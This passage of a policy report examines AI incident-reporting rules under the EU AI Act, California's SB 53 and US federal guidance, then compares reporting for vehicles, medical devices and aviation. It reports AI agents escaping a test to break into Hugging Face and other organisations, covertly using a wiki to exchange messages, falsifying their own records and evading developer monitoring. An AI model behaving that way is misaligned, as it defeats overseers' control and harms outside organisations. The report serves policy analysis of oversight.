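It is also much more expensive to shorten. A developer has to monitor its agents' web traffic as they work, or search old records for actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI has added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. Information Age reports that around the end of September, the company estimated that its search of past runs was costing more than $500,000 a day. The search was using about 7,000 graphics processors to process about 50 petabytes of data.

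Prompt notification requires very little by comparison. The developer needs a template, an up-to-date list of security contacts and a named person who can send the notice without waiting for the full investigation to finish. It also needs a deadline for sending the notice, because checking further facts could otherwise delay it indefinitely.

But a notification deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up detection. It could even discourage a company from searching its old records, since the deadline never starts for a breach the company doesn't find. The search that uncovered the Medicare breach was voluntary, and it exposed OpenAI to a prime minister's anger and a possible criminal inquiry, so another developer might decide it is safer not to search.

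### The US agencies' advice and its critics

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA list coordination with affected parties as one of ten key practices, separate from notifying the government and informing the public. Some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents.

The agencies also recommend an inbound reporting channel, which helps a victim who has noticed something and suspects a particular developer. Hugging Face could have used one in July if it had known whose agents it was dealing with. Services Australia and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered hadn't noticed anything, so they needed the developer to contact them.

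Parnes (2026) argued on 3 December, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies had not publicly replied by 5 December.

The criticism is partly fair. The agencies wrote mainly for those who train or test agents, not for a hospital or a small business that an agent has broken into. Developers can also ignore the advice because it is voluntary, and a victim can't make a developer hand over its logs.

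Most of the agencies' practices are meant to prevent incidents or stop them quickly, which helps potential victims more than a well-written notice would. Starting with developers also makes sense, because they control the agents and often hold the only complete record of what the agents did. But the agencies could do more for victims without any new law. For example, they could publish a short companion guide on how to recognise an AI agent in server logs, which records to save and what to ask the developer for.

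## Reporting to public authorities

A developer whose AI system breaks into another organisation may have to tell a public authority as well as the victim. But the AI-specific reporting laws in force in December 2026 cover very little. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and California's law applies mostly to death, injury or catastrophe. OpenAI told EU regulators about the Hugging Face breach, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. California officials said their state's law didn't require a report.

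| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually a national market surveillance authority | Not in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets deadlines such as 5 or 15 days | EU AI Office | Yes |
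| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | State authorities | From the start of 2027 |
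| US federal guidance | Organisations that train, test or use AI agents | Control incident or near miss | No legal deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers that put high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report any "serious incident". The Act defines this as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list these as death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

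The developer must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure and for certain widespread breaches of EU law. The first report can be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

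The deadline can start before the developer knows about an incident, because the Act counts from the day the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If a hospital using the system notices a serious incident on 1 March and tells the developer on 13 March, the developer seems to have only three days left to report it. Developers would be wise to have contracts that require customers to tell them about incidents much sooner.

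Reports usually go to the market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products are safe, in the country where the incident happened. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), developers will instead report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if their system is built on their own general-purpose model or is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

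These duties have almost no practical effect yet. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Orrick notes that the rules will cover listed systems sold before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

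Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not yet cover any systems because *Article 113* of the amended EU AI Act delays the sections that classify systems as high-risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the postponed duties.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft about eight weeks late, and no final version was known as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. That purpose conflicts somewhat with a definition that requires harm to have occurred. Once the rules apply, a company that fails to report could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham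 & Watkins.

### The most capable general-purpose models

The reporting duty in Article 55 is already in force and applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate, according to the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The definition of a serious incident is the same as for high-risk systems.

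The EU's voluntary Code of Practice replaces the vague deadline with fixed ones for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the limits as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission has also published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

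The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete information. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), models already on the market before the duties began in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so whether a developer has to report can depend on when its model was released.

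### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful models, which it calls frontier models. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

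- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The bar for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

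Only the last of these applies when no harm has occurred. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that existing laws require a report to include little more than a date and a brief summary. The report also goes only to the state, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, so the public may never see it.

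According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. The lower maximum is a small sum for the companies concerned and far below the EU's.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the beginning of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that they use essentially the same definition as California. According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York's original bill would have required a report even when there was only a potential for serious harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The state later amended the act to adopt California's definition. A company with nothing to report to California will therefore usually have nothing to report to New York either.

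### The US federal government

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test, but the federal government began asking for such reports in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on highly capable AI, said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

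No statute imposes that "must", and the task force had no reporting process when it made the demand. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing one. Hoefer describes a process in which companies would tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. No finished version was known as of early December.

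NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on 16 October, the day after the news of Michael's appointment. It sets up channels for organisations to tell the three agencies about near misses and about control incidents, which are significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits. The task force's demand also covers attacks on models and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its rules. A developer whose model has been jailbroken should therefore tell the task force, even though the jailbreak may not count as a control incident under the guidance.

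The agencies' descriptions don't quite match. The guidance includes control incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, whereas an NSA press release (2026) describes "significant actions with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. Staff at a developer who read only the press release could reasonably decide not to report an agent that gained control of an internal server and went no further. OpenAI's agents caused roughly this kind of incident in early July, a week before they broke into Hugging Face.

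Developers may report incidents without a legal duty, since most of them want good relations with the US government. Anthropic itself reported its model's visa applications to the government. But an authority that relies on goodwill will hear most from the companies that are already careful. It also can't tell whether a silent company had no incidents or chose not to report any.

### Three events and five definitions

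An event can be reportable under one definition but not another. The table below shows whether three events meet each definition, with the words that decide each result. It does not yet account for where each event happened or whether the law covers the developer.

The first event is the Hugging Face breach, and the second is the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The third is an invented case in which the hospital agent that cancelled 340 drug orders is a commercial product that runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models. Staff restore the orders by noon, but one patient misses a dose of heart medicine and spends two days in intensive care before recovering.

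| Definition | Hugging Face breach | False murder tip | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | Disputed: the disruption was not "irreversible", and any harm to property may not be "serious" | No: none of the listed harms is known to have occurred | Yes: "serious harm to a person's health" |
| "Critical safety incident" in the three US states | Probably not: it may not show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No: nobody was hurt, and any deception was not "against the frontier developer" | Unclear: there was an injury, but perhaps no "loss of control" |
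| US "control incident" | Yes: the actions were "uninstructed" and defeated security measures | Probably: it depends on whether one false tip is "significant" | Probably: it depends on "implicit" limits, since the agent had permission to cancel orders |
| OECD "incident" | Yes: "disruption" is enough | Probably a hazard at most: no listed harm | Yes: "injury or harm to the health of a person" |
| EU "personal data breach" | Only if it affected "personal data" | No known breach | Possibly: "accidental" loss or "alteration" of patients' records |

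The EU and the OECD use similar lists of harms, but the EU counts disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) classes the breach as an incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines within days, which counts strongly against classing the breach as an incident under the EU's wording. Few software failures are irreversible if the victim has good backups, so an event can be legally less serious because the victim was well prepared.

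Under US state laws, the Hugging Face breach could be reportable only as deception by a model. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, although public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exclusion for tests arguably didn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading.

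The evidence of deception has since become stronger, because METR found in August that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. The remaining element is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. The breach did far less than $1 billion in damage, but it showed that hundreds of agents could break into a well-defended company without anyone telling them to. A developer has 15 days to decide whether that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, a question experts could debate for months.

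The hospital case is the clearest example of harm, yet Article 73 might not require a report of the injury even after 2028. If the agent counts as a medical device, Article 73 limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because separate rules for medical devices cover injuries. If it isn't a medical device, it may not be a high-risk system at all. The developer of the underlying model might have to report the injury to the AI Office under Article 55, but it might never learn of the injury unless the hospital or the supplier told it.

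General data and cybersecurity laws would probably prompt the first reports, which the hospital would have to make. HSF Kramer (2026) points out that these laws can apply without a human attacker. The EU's data protection law covers accidental loss or alteration of personal data after a breach of security, and gives the organisation 72 hours to report the breach after becoming aware of it. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The hospital would have to check whether each law covers a faulty agent with valid access. If they do, the authorities could hear of the malfunction the next day, but from the hospital, which knows the least about its cause.

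### What regulators did about the Hugging Face breach

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the statute, but Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts, so the state reached its view without the best evidence on whether the agents had been deceptive.

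Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports can't show whether companies are complying, because the law's threshold is so high that there would be few reports even if every company obeyed it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation into the breach. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

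OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office. Legal experts disagree about whether it had to, for two main reasons.

One uncertainty is whether the breach caused the kind of harm that makes an incident serious. Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died or was injured and it didn't disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

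The other reason is that the agents were in a test. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI has said that it never released the model mainly responsible. But MLex (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and that it's unclear what happens when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems.

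The exemption seems a poor fit for this case. The usual reason to exempt laboratory tests is that they affect nobody outside the laboratory, which stopped being true when the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Some of the agents also ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market, the exemption would protect OpenAI much less. But a court could apply the exemption as written, and EU law would then impose no duty to report the most serious known incident of this kind.

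OpenAI's later behaviour suggests it reads the duty narrowly. In September, outside researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company hadn't filed a formal incident report.

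Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case from the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months before outside researchers found them. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web took this to mean a report about the wiki, but eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that case. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. He wouldn't say when the report he mentioned had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

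The AI Office has started to use its new powers. In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first known requests for information, sent to developers the Commission didn't name. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic over its models' intrusions at three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The Office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

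A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean the AI Office has found a violation. Fischer and Presta still described the matter as an open investigation on 30 November, and no finding or fine was known as of early December. The inquiry may eventually produce the first official answer on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Until then, developers must either report more than the law may require or risk a fine.

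### Whether to wait for harm

Harm-based thresholds have the advantage that harm is easier to verify than a near miss. They also keep the number of reports low enough for officials to read each one properly. A duty to report every close call would be harder to enforce, and it might make companies reluctant to look for problems. Candid reports can also help plaintiffs, so proposals for wider reporting often include a safe harbour, a promise to limit how authorities use the report.

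The main argument against requiring reports only after harm is that they arrive too late to prevent anything. Arnold and Llerena add that under a law covering only mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, the government would receive reports of events it would see on the news anyway. They also find the deception test circular, because the state can't know whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk until it has the information the report is supposed to provide. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

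Harm may also occur where the developer can't see it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone with a chemical or biological weapon, where the developer can see the conversation but perhaps not what the person does next. They propose that companies immediately report a few kinds of event, including the theft of a model's weights and loss of control, whatever the outcome. International health rules similarly require countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

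Which event triggers a reporting deadline can matter far more than how long the deadline is. The table shows when reports from OpenAI would have been due last summer under each of three possible triggers. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

| Event that starts the clock | Due in 72 hours | Due in 5 days | Due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: staff notice agents using the internet without permission | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
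| 27 June: staff confirm that test agents are moving through the research network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 20 July: responders find Hugging Face's credentials | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Under a harm-based rule, the reporting period would have begun on 20 July at the earliest. OpenAI publicly announced its role the next day, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have required a report before that announcement. If the May event had triggered reporting, even California's longer 15-day deadline would have required a report a month before the breach.

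An early report might not have prevented the breach. A state emergency office might have received a two-paragraph summary, filed it away and done nothing, and it would have needed expertise and legal powers to make OpenAI stop the test. The duty to report might have helped more inside the company. Someone would have had to write down what the agents were doing and ask someone senior to approve the report, and the leaders of the July response might then have known about the earlier warnings.

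The burden is a serious objection, though, because near misses can be very common. If a developer makes a million test runs a day, and in one of every 10,000 an agent tries to break a rule without consequence, that adds up to 36,500 near misses a year. If an official needs two hours to assess each report and works 1,800 hours a year, this developer would keep about 40 officials busy. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, so the true rate could be much higher.

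Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to reduce the reporting burden. Companies could report most events periodically, in anonymous totals. For more urgent events, they could send a short notice first and a full report after they have dealt with the problem. The law could also require very little information about a wide range of events, and detailed reports only for the worst ones. These ideas make a broad reporting threshold much more practical, but totals are useful only if companies count the same things.

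Another model is DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. According to Gomez and colleagues, it uses several moderate and measurable thresholds, including an outage of more than 24 hours, an effect on more than 10% of users, and a loss above €100,000. DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause. SB 53 has no such rule, so a fault that slightly injures one person at each of 60 hospitals would count as 60 small incidents.

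For AI agents, a good trigger would be an event that staff can observe without having to prove harm or deception. A law could require a short report within a few days whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission or gains control of its operator's security tools. This rule would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three companies that Gemini entered. It would leave out the thousands of failed attempts, which could go into a monthly total. It would also miss the hypothetical hospital case, where the agent used only access it was supposed to have. A harm-based rule works well in that case, because nurses would notice a patient in danger long before an engineer could explain what the agent had done.

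## Incident reporting for vehicles, medical devices and aircraft

In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A reporting rule gave Waymo five days to report the crash to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a crash report prompted the investigation that NHTSA opened on 28 January. In October and November, Waymo cars had eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes. The rule didn't require Waymo to report any of them, because the cars hit nothing.

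NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021, while the US reporting systems for medical devices and aircraft are decades old. All three have run long enough to show which failures they catch and which they miss.

### The US order on automated-vehicle crashes

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies only to companies that the regulator names, which numbered 106 as of May 2026. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must report a crash within five calendar days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. The same deadline applies if a self-driving car crashes and a vehicle is towed away. Companies must report most other crashes of self-driving cars, such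 as those with more than $1,000 in damage, by the 15th of the following month.

The deadline for reporting a crash starts when a company has "notice" of it, and an unconfirmed customer complaint or news story counts as notice. The AI laws now in force mostly give developers more room to decide whether an event qualifies for reporting. Late or untruthful crash reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

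The order's main limit is that it counts an event as a crash only if there is physical contact. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It already expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, at roughly two hours each. It also rejected requests to collect mileage and to have the reports independently verified.

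These choices make sense for a system meant to give early leads on defects. Verification would delay the first report, and NHTSA can compare the reports with police records, complaints and news coverage, then open an investigation. But the company involved in a crash writes the first account NHTSA sees. It can also ask NHTSA to keep that account confidential, which removes the most useful part of the report from the public database.

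### What Cruise left out in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Under the version of the federal crash-reporting order then in force, Cruise had to file a report within a day and update it after ten days. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports.

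Leaving the dragging out of the reports hid the malfunction and made the event look like an unlucky crash with no obvious defect. A human driver had caused the first impact, and a careful person driving the Cruise car might also have hit the pedestrian. Cruise's software caused the dragging when it misjudged the collision and carried out a manoeuvre meant to clear the road.

The car's cameras had recorded everything, and regulators eventually saw the full video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. Two months later, Cruise signed an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report and promised to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

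Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that staff had tried to play the video for regulators over a poor internet connection and hadn't described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than any plan to deceive, but regulators still got an incomplete account. A developer of general-purpose AI could just as easily leave out the important part of an incident, and there may be no street camera or injured witness to contradict it.

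### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

US manufacturers must also report safety defects, even if no crash has occurred, and Waymo's freeway problem entered the federal record this way. The spring dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote. The autumn incident counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

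| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo records six events in which cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software |
| 16 to 29 June | All 3,871 affected cars that can drive without a human receive an update |
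| 25 June | Waymo begins to return cars to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two new recalls |

Waymo noticed the problem early. Its safety committee met the day after the five events of 19 April, and it restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area events. The recall was also quick for the car industry, because Waymo owns every affected car and could send the update without asking customers to visit a garage.

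By 29 June every car had the new software, which completed the recall but didn't show that the software worked. On 5 November three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A video of that attempt spread widely before the state's ban became public on 17 November.

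California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the problem had returned after earlier corrections. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is a much better condition for restarting the service than proof that a fix has been installed. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, while its cars continue to run on ordinary streets.

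The June update may still have helped. Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in spring and in autumn, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars entered closed lanes less often after the update. The same article dates the return of freeway service to late July, a month later than Waymo's filing does, which would make the comparison even harder.

Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November Waymo had no fix for it other than keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished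 the update for the intersection problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

It isn't unusual for a recall to begin without a fix. In a letter about Waymo's earlier recall over flooded roads, NHTSA (2026) wrote that a remedy was still under development and that Waymo had tightened its weather limits in the meantime. Fixes that may not work are more worrying. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had passed stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's monitoring had found an early case that September. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it.

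### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's cars have nevertheless crashed much less often than human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo found 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. The company also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 95%, but that percentage is much less certain because it implies only about three actual crashes.

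TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that supports this. Over about 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

These comparisons apply to the roads where Waymo drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets. If the current analysis does the same, it provides little evidence about freeways.

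The crash data also leave out events without contact, such as a car passing a school bus, entering a work zone or trying to overtake the police. Eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. The real chance of a collision may be far lower, but establishing that from crash counts would require the fault to occur many more times with construction workers nearby.

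NHTSA's public data can't be used to determine how safe the cars are either. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and NHTSA warns that the order isn't designed for comparing companies. NHTSA also notes that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones, and vice versa.

An average over 270 million miles can easily hide a fault that appears only when workers have closed a lane, so Waymo can be right about its injury record even if California is right about the hazard.

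### Medical devices and the wrong prediction

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that harmed nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent a serious danger to public health.

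Hospitals have ten working days to report a death linked to a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer alone. They don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody. The FDA has long published device reports in a database called MAUDE. The agency can ask a company for more information and, if necessary, order a recall, though most companies recall their products voluntarily.

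The FDA's form works well for an infusion pump that stops pumping. It has fields for the model, lot and serial numbers, and for whether the manufacturer can get the device back for inspection. If a program that checks brain scans for strokes misses one, there is no broken part to send back, and the same software could be running in hundreds of hospitals. An investigator would want the scan, the program's score for it and the alert threshold, but the form has no dedicated fields for these.

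A doctor may not realise that there is anything to report when a stroke-detection program malfunctions. If the manufacturer promised that the program would catch 90% of strokes, it should miss about 100 in every 1,000. If a new type of scanner reduces the share it catches to 85%, the program will miss about 150. Nobody can tell which 50 misses are the extra ones, and any single miss fits the manufacturer's specification. The malfunction is visible only in the miss rate, which can't be calculated from individual reports because they don't show how many patients the program examined.

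Studies of the FDA's data suggest that missing information in incident reports is a real problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. AI may have played a part in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34.5%) didn't contain enough information to tell whether it had.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 reported events involving medical devices from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of events. Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm. A blurred image is much easier to notice than a wrong conclusion drawn from a clear one, so the 82% probably reflects what people report more than how often each kind of failure occurs.

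Reports are also scarce. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. Safe devices would also produce few reports, so the low number alone is little evidence of underreporting. But Babic and colleagues argue that the system has no good way to record gradual changes in a model's performance or in the patients it is used on, the problems hospitals would most expect from such software.

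The system also misses software that never went through the FDA, such as Epic's original sepsis model.

### Confidential reports and accident investigation in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

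The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, took over the reports the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports of close calls and unsafe conditions from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

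NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report to ask questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and add the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

The FAA may not use these reports as evidence against the people who sent them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it. But it will normally waive the fine or suspension, provided that the mistake was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days, and the reporter had no violation in the previous five years. The protection excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the relevant authorities with the names attached.

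Because people choose whether to report, the database can't show how often incidents happen. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous, or just that pilots have become more willing to report problems there.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency from the FAA, investigates aircraft accidents. An operator must notify the board immediately of an accident or certain serious malfunctions, and must preserve the wreckage and recorders. The airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts, but the board excludes anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The board looks for the probable cause and does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It can only make recommendations, so the FAA decides whether to ground an aircraft or order a repair.

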